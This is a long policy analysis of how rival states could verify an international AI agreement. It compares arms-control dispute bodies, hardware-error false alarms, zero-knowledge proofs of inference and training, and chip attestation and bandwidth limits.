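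A commission like this lets governments explain themselves in private without revealing secrets to third countries. In 1979 the Carter administration said that the Soviet Union had either stopped each activity the United States had questioned in the commission or supplied information that settled the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that critics thought the administration had simply accepted some violations. One of them, the Pentagon official Richard Perle, called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said the problem was violations.

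The commission's best-known failure concerned a huge radar that an American satellite detected in July 1983, under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help run a missile defence. Soviet officials said this one was for tracking objects in space. By August 1988 the United States had pressed its complaint for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere, according to an official statement published by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to parliament in October 1989 (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989)), and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar.

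Later commissions had the same weakness. The INF Treaty's commission had not met for 13 years when the United States called a meeting about Russia's new missile (Reif, 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*). The two sides met in November 2016 and made no progress (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). Russia called off a session of the New START commission planned for November 2022, and it never took place.

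An AI commission would also need qualified staff with the authority to make decisions. The United States and China agreed to a new AI dialogue at their May 2026 summit, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has an institution that combines technical expertise with political authority. The officials who know how to evaluate models often can't commit their governments. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing channel with technical officials, industry representatives and a procedure for reviewing incidents, which might be a modest start.

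### An international council

An international organisation can separate fact-finding from judgement. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report the facts and a board of 35 states votes on whether they amount to non-compliance. No single state can block the board's finding. But the agency depends on the UN Security Council for penalties, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them.

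On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, with 19 states in favour, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The board restated this reason in a later resolution (IAEA (2026)). Iran called the decision political and announced a new enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that after another resolution that November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites.

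The board did not report the breach to the Security Council until September 2026 (The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight states abstained, and one couldn't vote because it was behind on its payments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The other 23 voted in favour. By then the finding was 15 months old and the dispute was unresolved. China and Russia could also veto any new penalty.

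An AI agreement might have a much smaller council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that would decide whether a state has violated the agreement. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. Inspections of suspected sites would require consensus, so either member could block an inspection on its own territory. In a dispute between the two, the council would work much like a joint commission, but with an international technical staff that would have to give both governments all the information it receives. Each government could then reach its own conclusion from the same records, even if the council was deadlocked.

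### A neutral state or laboratory

A third country could run the tests and judge the results, and it would have less reason to favour either side. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider putting a data centre that both sides have checked on neutral ground. But few countries have the staff for such a centre and depend on neither rival for chips or protection. The host could also block a finding by withholding its report, and either rival could expel the host's inspectors.

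The Korean armistice of 1953 shows how a panel nominated by both sides can fail. Four countries that had not fought in the war were to check that neither side brought in additional troops or weapons. The UN Command, which led the forces in the South, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North's side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each side accused the other of violations, but the panel was evenly split and often couldn't agree on a finding. In 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South. A year later it announced that it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons, citing violations by the North.

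### Several independent machines

In Cankaya's auditing environment, machines trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party must all agree on a verdict, so any of the three parties could block a finding by making its machine disagree. If two votes out of three were enough, the third party's machine would decide every dispute between the other two, so they would again need a third party they both trusted.

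Independent measurements have settled an arms-control dispute before. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia, which had signed the test ban treaty a year earlier, had carried out a nuclear test at its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists in several countries, using separate stations, traced the tremor to a point under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. In November the CIA said that a panel of outside experts had also concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion. The dispute ended without a vote because anyone with a seismometer in range could check the location.

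### A public ledger

A blockchain can run the last calculation automatically. The parties would agree on the program in advance, and computers in many countries would run it and record the same verdict. Neither party could later change the rules. But a blockchain can be used to settle only the question about arithmetic, and it would make public the 16,384 weights and 16,384 other numbers that go into the calculation. It also needs deadlines for each party's moves, so an honest party could lose because its connection failed. The computers' operators could block a verdict by refusing to process it.

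No arms-control treaty has used a ledger to settle disputes. The closest precedent is a financial dispute that began in June 2016, when someone exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain and took about $50 million. The code had run as written, but a month later most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that returned the money. A minority kept using the old version, which became a separate currency. Most users had overruled the program because they disliked its result, and two governments could reject a ledger's result in the same way.

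### Cheating, a faulty chip or a software error

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls the difficulty of explaining a mismatch the "attribution problem". The checks deter less if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

Repeating a check on a second machine exposes most errors made by the verifier's chips. But an error made by the prover's chip stays in the record, so even an honest prover would lose the dispute.

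The number of false alarms depends on how often chips make unnoticed errors, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare, citing studies from 2011 and 2015. One found at most one memory error per billion hours of use, and the other at most 30. Large training runs suggest a much higher rate. Meta traced six errors during 54 days of its Llama run, which amounts to one per 3.5 million chip-hours.

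Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report on a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs that had 37 interruptions from silent data corruption or other numerical problems. If each server had eight GPUs, their overall failure rate implies that the job ran for about 74 days, with one such interruption per 1.5 million chip-hours. This counts only problems that Meta noticed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours.

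Suppose the verifier makes a million checks, each repeating a fixed amount of the prover's work. An error on either side causes a mismatch, so each check exposes twice that amount of work to error. The expected numbers of false alarms are:

| Chip-hours per error | One chip-minute per check | One chip-hour per check | 100 chip-hours per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million (Llama run) | 0.01 | 0.6 | 57 |
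| 1.5 million (later Meta job) | 0.02 | 1.3 | 130 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 200 | 20,000 |

Hardware would cause almost no false alarms in checks of single requests to a model, but it could cause thousands in checks of training. Salpekar and colleagues' investigations each took several hours to several days, on machines that Meta owned. At one day per case, one team would need more than five years to investigate 2,000 alarms.

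Software mistakes could add many more false alarms. If one check in 10,000 used the wrong batch size or library version, a million checks would produce 100 false alarms even on perfect chips. These might be easier to explain than chip errors, because a bad update affects many checks in the same way.

The two sides could agree on how many mismatches to expect and investigate only if there were more. If errors were independent and 20 were expected, chance would produce 40 or more only about once in 19,000 times. But errors are not independent. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, so one bad server could easily account for an excess. A sensible agreement would therefore limit the number of faulty servers as well as mismatches, and require the prover to remove each faulty server from use.

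### Evidence from the chip itself

Hardware faults sometimes leave recognisable traces. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated permanent defects in an Nvidia H100. One defect in a tensor core produced three-by-three patches of wrong numbers, with the same bit flipped in each. A defect in the chip's fast memory corrupted a whole row. These errors tend to recur, unlike a flip caused by a cosmic ray, so an investigator could rerun the disputed calculation on the prover's original chip and see whether the error came back.

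Such a test could miss a faulty chip, because some defects appear only at certain temperatures or voltages. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations of a data-centre GPU, fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors changed only one bit. An investigator who expected every genuine fault to be a single flipped bit would therefore accuse many honest provers. A prover with a defective chip could also blame it for a deliberate change, so a match with a known defect supports an innocent explanation but doesn't prove it.

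The size and effect of the error also matter. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped to enormous values. This looks like a hardware fault, since such a change would be unlikely to improve a model. A mismatch that disappears when investigators add undeclared training examples would point strongly to cheating. In less clear cases, the judges would probably have to consider the prover's whole record, including how often its machines failed and whether it reported the failures before anyone asked.

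### From a mismatch to an accusation

Cankaya's overview doesn't cover the investigation stage, and requires only that it always attribute the mismatch to either a technical error or malice. That may be impossible if the faulty chip has since failed completely or the evidence fits both explanations. Wasil and colleagues also leave how to handle violations to future work.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it checks the suspicious site or type of work more often. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount all the material at a plant, a process slow and expensive enough to encourage careful record-keeping. After that, the prover could allow the tests to reveal more information, or let more people read its records, starting with its own employees and ending with the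 verifier's experts.

In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its declared machines during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those machines, but at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, shutting down 16,384 H100s would cost about $790,000 a day.

Deadlines keep the prover from stalling while a run continues. Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Llama run would have been about 7% complete after five days. If the explanation failed, the accuser could turn to the council, which could ask its technical staff for more documents, hold closed sessions or approve an inspection.

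Some cases would still end without a clear answer. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties for these, or penalties applied with some probability, so that a state can't build up a large breach from many small, ambiguous ones. This makes sense as deterrence, but it would sometimes punish an honest state for a broken chip. More monitoring would be easier to accept than sanctions in such a case, since it would also help settle the doubt.

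### What a verdict could lead to

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a finding of violation could lead to extra monitoring, limits on AI work, the surrender of chips or a call for sanctions. The council could also recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The draft describes these as a last resort and requires a public statement of each action's purpose and the conditions for ending it. But a state could act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. Because the consequences could be so severe, an unexplained mismatch should lead only to further checks. Daley suggests milder responses, such as more inspections or suspending market access the two sides had granted each other.

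A referee that can't impose any of this may seem to add nothing, and the history of arms control partly supports this objection. By 1985 the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of 14 violations, some of them only "possible" or "questionable", but had done nothing about them, according to the Los Angeles Times. The board's finding against Iran did not restore inspections. A state that already believes an accusation may not wait for a referee. In March 2018 more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over the Salisbury poisoning, two weeks before the OPCW confirmed what the poison was.

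Still, evidence that others can check changes how they act, and this can make cheating more harmful to the cheater. The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best example. Its location was plain to see, and even prominent American supporters of arms control rejected the Soviet explanation, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a treaty to reduce long-range weapons, and the radar stood in the way. The violation became too damaging for the Soviet Union to defend, even though the commission could not punish it.

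The INF dispute, by contrast, ended with the treaty's collapse. The United States released the missile's Russian name in late 2017 and more details a year later. NATO said in December 2017 that the missile raised "serious concerns", and in December 2018 it declared Russia in violation. Russia kept denying the violation. Krepon suspects that Russia's generals had never liked the treaty and wanted the missiles back. The evidence may have helped persuade America's allies, but Russia did not want anything from them badly enough to give up the missiles.

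A dispute game could produce better evidence than either case. The accuser could publish the last calculation without exposing a spy or a satellite, and any government could repeat it. The prover couldn't call the record a forgery if it had signed the hashes before the dispute. This evidence would matter most to a state that depends on others for chips, customers or the agreement's benefits. A state that needed none of these could admit the calculation was wrong, blame a faulty chip and continue as before.

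## Cryptographic proofs instead of reruns

In a dispute game, a second party has to repeat the prover's work, and it sees the prover's secrets unless a sealed room contains them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover does all the work and sends a short mathematical proof that it computed the result correctly. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Such proofs used to take far too much computation for large AI models, but the amount needed for inference has fallen sharply since 2025. For training, there is a detailed design but no working system.

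### Checking a product without repeating it

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a prover multiplies two matrices, A and B, and reports the product as C. The verifier picks a column of random numbers, x, and multiplies it by B and then by A. The verifier also multiplies x by C. The two results match if C is right and almost always differ if any number in C is wrong.

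Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If x is (1, 2), then Bx is (17, 23) and A(Bx) is (63, 143). But Cx is (63, 145), so C must be wrong.

The test saves no computation on matrices this small. For the 2.8 × 10^16-operation multiplication in the Llama example, the test would take about 2.2 × 10^12 operations, or 1/12,500 as many.

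Rounding would spoil the comparison, so most proof systems use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number p. The chance of missing a false product is then at most 1 in p. To keep the matrices secret, the prover commits to them and masks the values that go into the proof. It gets the random numbers by hashing its commitment, so it can't simply choose convenient ones. A zkSNARK is a short proof that combines such tests for a whole program and needs no exchange of messages.

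### Which conditions a proof removes

A cryptographic proof lets others check the work without having enough chips to rerun it. If a prover sends a false proof to several states, one honest checker can show the others that it fails, and a state that trusts nobody can run the check itself. The checker's hardware doesn't matter, so a state with only Huawei chips could check work done on Nvidia chips. A public program does the referee's arithmetic, so no referee has to see any weights.

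The claim still has to specify a definite computation, and governments still have to decide what to do when a proof fails or never arrives. Silent hardware errors also remain a problem, because an honest prover could not prove a training step in which a chip produced a wrong number.

Replacing reruns with cryptographic proofs does not help detect undeclared compute. A developer could prove every step of one training run while using other chips for a second. A proof also does not show where the computation took place. Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof of inference shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU produced it. To find out what particular chips were doing, a verifier also needs physical evidence, such as hashes from network taps.

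### The falling cost of proving inference

In February 2025, Arun and colleagues wrote that producing a proof took 10,000 or more times the resources of the computation itself. Proving a single pass through a network with 125 million weights took over a minute. They designed Verde partly because of this overhead.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a much cheaper system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. The provider first publishes a commitment to a model's weights and can then prove that a given answer came from those weights.

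The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds.

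Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The baseline was the same model running in 8-bit arithmetic on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Song adds that this baseline is the time a model takes to read text, which it can do many tokens at a time. Writing text usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio should be somewhat lower with writing as the baseline.

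Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds, roughly 5,700 times faster, though the two systems may have used different hardware. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed partly to proving only the weights each token uses and partly to proving finished requests in batches. FlashProve proves only 17 tokens a second when it handles a request on its own.

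FlashProve can't yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which rules out long documents and most work by AI agents. Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress". In June, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* described such systems as early-stage infrastructure that could not replace ordinary high-volume serving, and that description still seems right.

Rounding causes another problem because, according to Song, FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, while providers normally serve a version that rounds. When two words are almost equally likely, the two versions may choose different words, leaving an honest provider without a valid proof of its answer. A missing proof can also leak a little information about the hidden calculation. The provider could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version, but it would have to change its product for the audit.

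States would need to trust the checking program too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that a reference checker accepts only the statements the security theorem covers. A faster checker for everyday use agreed with it on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The code is open source, so each state's experts could compare the three.

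Developers may want this technology for their own purposes. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that it could protect a model in use against tampering by insiders. An agreement might therefore be able to adopt a system that companies have already built and tested.

### Proving only a sample

Proving everything that 16,384 H100s could process would take another 1.2 to 1.5 million H100s. But a verifier can learn a lot from a small sample. The provider commits to a log of all its requests and answers, and a public source of random numbers then selects which entries it has to prove.

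As with training segments, checking 300 randomly chosen answers would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that used the wrong model for 1% of its answers, however long the log. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes. The verifier would receive 5.6 gigabytes of proofs and need about an hour and a half to check them.

Proving one answer in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time, while proving one in a hundred would take about as much GPU time as serving the customers. The verifier would also have to account for the chips that produce the proofs, since they could be used for other work. Proving a sample of logged answers wouldn't reveal requests missing from the log, so the verifier would also need to compare the log with the site's traffic.

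Song samples calculations within each answer. The provider runs its normal software, then proves a random selection of the calculations, with a tolerance for rounding. By default the proof covers 315 samples, enough to catch a provider that gets half the work wrong. Catching one that gets a tenth wrong takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving.

The sample counts are this high because the provider's own commitment determines the selection. A dishonest provider could keep making new commitments until it got a convenient selection, so each attempt must have only a tiny chance of success. If somebody else supplies the random numbers, as a verifier under an AI agreement easily could, 153 samples are enough, though for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

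Song's system is still far from ready for large models. With 153 samples, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes of GPU time. The mathematical argument that this version keeps all secrets is also unfinished.

### A design for training

Proofs of training have to cover the backward pass and the weight updates as well as the forward pass, over a million or more steps. Earlier systems proved only single steps. One took about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove a step of light fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

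Their own design avoids most of this cost by proving only samples of the run. It has six parts:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights, and a description of the model and training procedure. All three stay private.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
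3. During training, the GPUs hash six arrays in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain, with each step linked to the one before.
4. Network taps hash the traffic between servers. Without them, every hash would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
5. The auditor picks a step, an array, and some random positions in it. The developer reruns the step on its own GPUs, starting from saved weights. It then proves that the numbers at those positions match the published hashes and follow from their inputs.
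6. Each proof carries a running total of FLOP and shows that the total is still below a limit the developer set in advance.

The cryptography is the part of a proof that takes the most computation, and the design applies it to very few numbers. The auditor checks 4,605 positions in each array, which would be about one output number in 185 million for the large Llama multiplication. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the equations that a proof has to satisfy. The constraints describe the sign, exponent and digits of every number, so the proof can follow the chip's rounding instead of a whole-number version of the arithmetic.

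That requires an accurate description of the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the chip as adding products one at a time with standard rounding, but the tensor cores that Cankaya emulated don't work that way. The constraints would have to reproduce such details for every type of chip.

If 1% of the numbers in an array are false, a check of 4,605 random positions will miss all of them with a probability of 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. But the same check will almost certainly miss a single false number among billions. Random checks could also miss a few false steps in a long run, whereas a dispute between two complete runs would expose them.

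The running total would help with laws that set compute thresholds. A developer subject to the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold could prove its count instead of estimating it to within 30%. The count covers only steps in the published chain, though, so it would not include a second run. The same method could prove that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the training data as forbidden, without anyone outside the company reading the data. The proof would not show whether the classifier labeled the data correctly.

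### What it would cost, and what it omits

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their changes would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a run like Meta's, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of that is for making the run exactly repeatable. They estimate 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing, assuming a faster program than the one they tested, and a fraction of a percent for the proofs themselves. If these estimates are right, a 67-day run would take between one and seven days longer.

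They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029. They think six to ten years is realistic for developing special verification chips.

Challenges would have to come quickly unless the developer kept more records. The design stores the weights for the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes but covers less than ten minutes of the Llama run. Storing the weights for all million steps would take 810 petabytes, more than three times Meta's storage. The developer could instead replay the training from an earlier checkpoint. With a hundred checkpoints for the whole run, the replay might take up to 16 hours per challenge.

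The design covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, but only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or traffic between GPUs inside one server. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, and developers now spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, so the design leaves out much of what an agreement would need to check today.

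Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass of a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. They presumably mean a proof that follows the chip's real arithmetic, since the fine-tuning system with 13 billion weights already proved one in whole numbers. A fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to rethink the protocol. They also have to work out how the data in network traffic corresponds to the arrays in the training program, and how to tell a chip error from cheating.

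### Choosing between reruns and proofs

| | Reruns and dispute games | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for inference | Up to about one more run of each answer checked | About 70–95 times the GPU time of each answer proved |
| Cost for training | A second full run, or a few percent of one for a sample | An estimated 2–10% on top of training, plus the proofs |
| Secrecy | Whoever reruns the work sees weights and data, unless a sealed room contains them | Weights stay with the prover; the training design reveals the number of layers and the rough size |
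| Trust needed | One honest party with enough suitable chips | The cryptography and the checking program, plus network taps for training |
| Readiness for inference | Prototypes that work with ordinary serving software | A prototype for requests of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Readiness for training | A public run with 1.6 billion weights that anyone can replay | A design with no working system |

Proofs make the most sense for inference, where the provider's weights are valuable and a few hundred checks can be enough. Two rivals could test this now by using FlashProve on short requests to an openly published model. For training, reruns are the only method anyone could use soon, although it is hard to keep the data secret.

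The two methods could also be combined by using a cryptographic proof for the last step of a dispute. At the end of a dispute over the Llama run, the referee sees 16,384 weights and as many numbers calculated from the training text. A proof of that last calculation would take roughly 1.5 million constraints, plus those for the hashes, and would hide all of these numbers. States could then use a public ledger to check the calculation without publishing any part of the model. The reruns leading up to that calculation would still need protection.

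### Records that must hold for years

Some disputes might begin years after a run, so the records have to remain trustworthy for that long. By then, researchers might have found better attacks on the cryptography behind the records, or somebody might have built a quantum computer powerful enough to break parts of it.

Commitments and dispute games depend on hash functions, and most cryptographers expect good ones to resist attacks by quantum computers. FlashProve also relies on hash functions, and Anthropic considers it secure against quantum computers, according to Razzaq.

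Digital signatures are a more likely weak point. A state signs its hashes so that it can't later disown them. If somebody found a way to forge that kind of signature, the state could dismiss an old record as a fake. The parties could prevent this by using signatures designed to resist quantum computers and giving several other states copies of the hashes on the day they are made.

Even if a hash function were broken, older commitments would keep some of their value, because finding a second file to match an existing hash is generally much harder than preparing two matching files together. But a prover who already knew of the weakness could have prepared two such files before committing. AI developers and intelligence agencies may well learn of weaknesses before anyone else, so hashing each record with two unrelated functions from the start would be safer.

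This precaution takes little computation for stored files but much more inside a proof. The training design uses Poseidon, a newer function made for use in proofs, for most of its hashes. Checking that a number belongs to a Merkle tree with 30 levels takes about 1,500 constraints with Poseidon, but at least 225,000 with SHA-256, which cryptographers have studied for much longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that similar functions could replace Poseidon, but a replacement would protect only the runs that began after the change.

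## Trusted chips instead of reruns

Reruns and cryptographic proofs check a computation by its results. A third method, called attestation, relies on the chip to keep the record. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about what it is running, and the verifier checks the signature. Signing takes almost no computing, so a chip could do it every minute and cover all its work, including work that its owner never declared. But the verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and rival states are unlikely to trust the same company.

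### How a chip signs for its work

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs offer confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's code and data from whoever operates the machines. Attestation is one of these features, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, which ordinary software can't read, and a certificate that lets others check signatures made with that key.
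2. When the chip starts up, it hashes its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The resulting hashes, or measurements, change if anyone alters the firmware.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements, so its owner can't pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's list of correct values.

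Nvidia includes a check of this kind in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips. Software on each server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but it supports only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it can't be used on the 16,384 older H100s in the Llama example.

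A pass shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with unaltered, up-to-date firmware, but not which model it is running. To learn that, the verifier needs a second report from the server's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD, which can hash a program as it loads and sign the result. If both sides have approved a program that hashes the model's weights before using them, its output can identify the model. The verifier then has to trust two chip makers and the approved program.

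Scher and Thiergart suggest using this arrangement for safety tests, and so does *Attestable Audits*. Comparing the tested model's hash with that of the model in public use would show whether the developer had submitted a different model for testing.

A signed statement about training could contain much more. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the versions of the data and code, the optimizer settings and random seeds, the type of chip, the start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. It proposes that organisations quarantine any model that arrives without enough of this evidence. But ordinary software signs the statement in this design. The signature shows who made the statement and which file it describes, but a developer could still sign a false one. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

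### Covering the undeclared hours

Suppose every chip kept a running count of its operations and signed the count once a minute, along with a hash of the program it was running. The 16,384 chips would produce about 23.6 million reports a day, or 24 gigabytes at one kilobyte each. A computer that checked a thousand signatures a second would need about six and a half hours to check a day's reports. By comparison, rerunning 300 segments of the Llama run takes 1,024 H100s about a month.

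In the 100-day example, signed counts adding up to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP would show that 1.8 × 10^25 were missing from the declaration. If a chip stopped reporting for a while, its next report would still reveal any work done in between, as long as its count could only go up, even after a restart.

Attestation also avoids the rounding problem, because nobody has to reproduce the result. A chip that makes a silent arithmetic error can still sign an accurate statement of which program it ran, so the error doesn't make an honest prover look guilty.

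Fleet Intelligence is still far from this. It collects figures on power, memory use and how busy each chip is, but Nvidia describes signatures only for the firmware check. The usage figures come through software on the owner's machines, so a determined owner might falsify them. Nvidia first presented the service as an opt-in tool to help customers spot faults and idle chips, and it wasn't designed to catch a hostile state.

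### Hardware that can refuse

The best-known proposal for adding a security processor to AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a secure processor would sit beside each AI chip and carry out whatever checks the parties had agreed on. For example, it could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. An enclosure around the chip and the processor would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

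Unlike the firmware check, a FlexHEG could also prevent violations. Its secure processor could control which other chips its chip exchanges data with, which would limit how many chips can work on one model.

A limit on bandwidth would have a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to anything outside. Suppose each group had an outside link of one gigabit per second. Training the Llama model across many groups in the usual way would require each group to send an update for all 405 billion weights at every step. At two bytes per weight, each update would be 810 gigabytes. Sending it would take 1.8 hours, compared with the 5.8 seconds Meta needed for a whole step, so a million steps would take about 205 years.

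The same link would hardly affect customers. If each chip wrote 2,000 tokens a second and each token took four bytes, the whole group would send about one megabyte a second, less than 1% of the link's capacity. Scher and Thiergart consider this limit especially promising, partly because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the prover's code. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If they reduced the traffic a hundredfold, the run would take about two years, which would still slow a forbidden project considerably, though a smaller model would need less time.

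Hardware that can block a program gives power to whoever writes its rules. A government that controlled the rules for another state's chips might shut them down in a crisis. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution with tools that combine verification and enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The parties could also leave out remote shutdown and use the hardware only for reporting.

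### Who made the chip

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, issues their certificates and runs the service that checks them. If China had to use Nvidia chips to prove its compliance, it would worry that they might leak its secrets or shut down on American orders. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, but Nvidia denied building any backdoors. If China used Huawei chips instead, the United States would worry that Huawei could help the Chinese government sign false reports. A manufacturer could do this without altering any chip in the data centre, by issuing certificates for keys that belong to no chip.

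Neither state can establish that the chips are trustworthy by opening a few of them, because a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this approach. They also expect states might have to replace AI chips that turn out to be insecure.

The prover also controls the building, and researchers with physical access to machines have defeated commercial secure enclaves. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could sign anything in that chip's name. Confidential computing was developed mainly for customers who rent machines from a cloud company with a reputation to protect, whereas a state that wanted to break an agreement would have laboratories and years to work on its own chips.

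The simplest response is to guard the site with inspectors, cameras and seals, which could keep the prover's staff from working on a chip unobserved. An enclosure that shows or reacts to tampering would reduce the need for guards, but Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing such enclosures as work still to be done. An enclosure that destroys the chip also has to avoid false alarms. If one in a thousand enclosures went off by accident each year, a site with 16,384 H100s would lose about 16 chips a year, worth nearly half a million dollars.

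Neither measure helps against a flaw that was in the chip from the start. To guard against such flaws, states could require two security processors beside each AI chip, one made by each side, and accept only reports that both had signed. Forging a report would then require the help of both makers. But either processor could block a report by not signing it, and the prover would have to allow its rival's device next to its most valuable secrets.

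The two sides could also inspect the design together. Baker and colleagues recommend that the parts of a chip that handle security have open-source designs, which experts from any country could examine. These parts are much smaller than the rest of the chip. The makers of leading AI chips would have to adopt the designs, and inspectors would then need to check that the finished chips matched them. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a real chip with its published design as another open problem.

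If laboratories could make that comparison reliably, they wouldn't need to scan many chips. To perform 10^25 undeclared FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, a prover would need about 2,900 H100s that misreported their work, or 18% of the chips at the example site. A random sample of sixteen chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Even if scanning destroyed all sixteen, the loss would be about $480,000.

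This calculation should reassure the verifier more than the prover. A prover who fears leaks must worry about a single altered chip among thousands, which a small sample would almost certainly miss. Sampling also can't find a flaw in the design, since every chip would still match the design.

### When such hardware might exist

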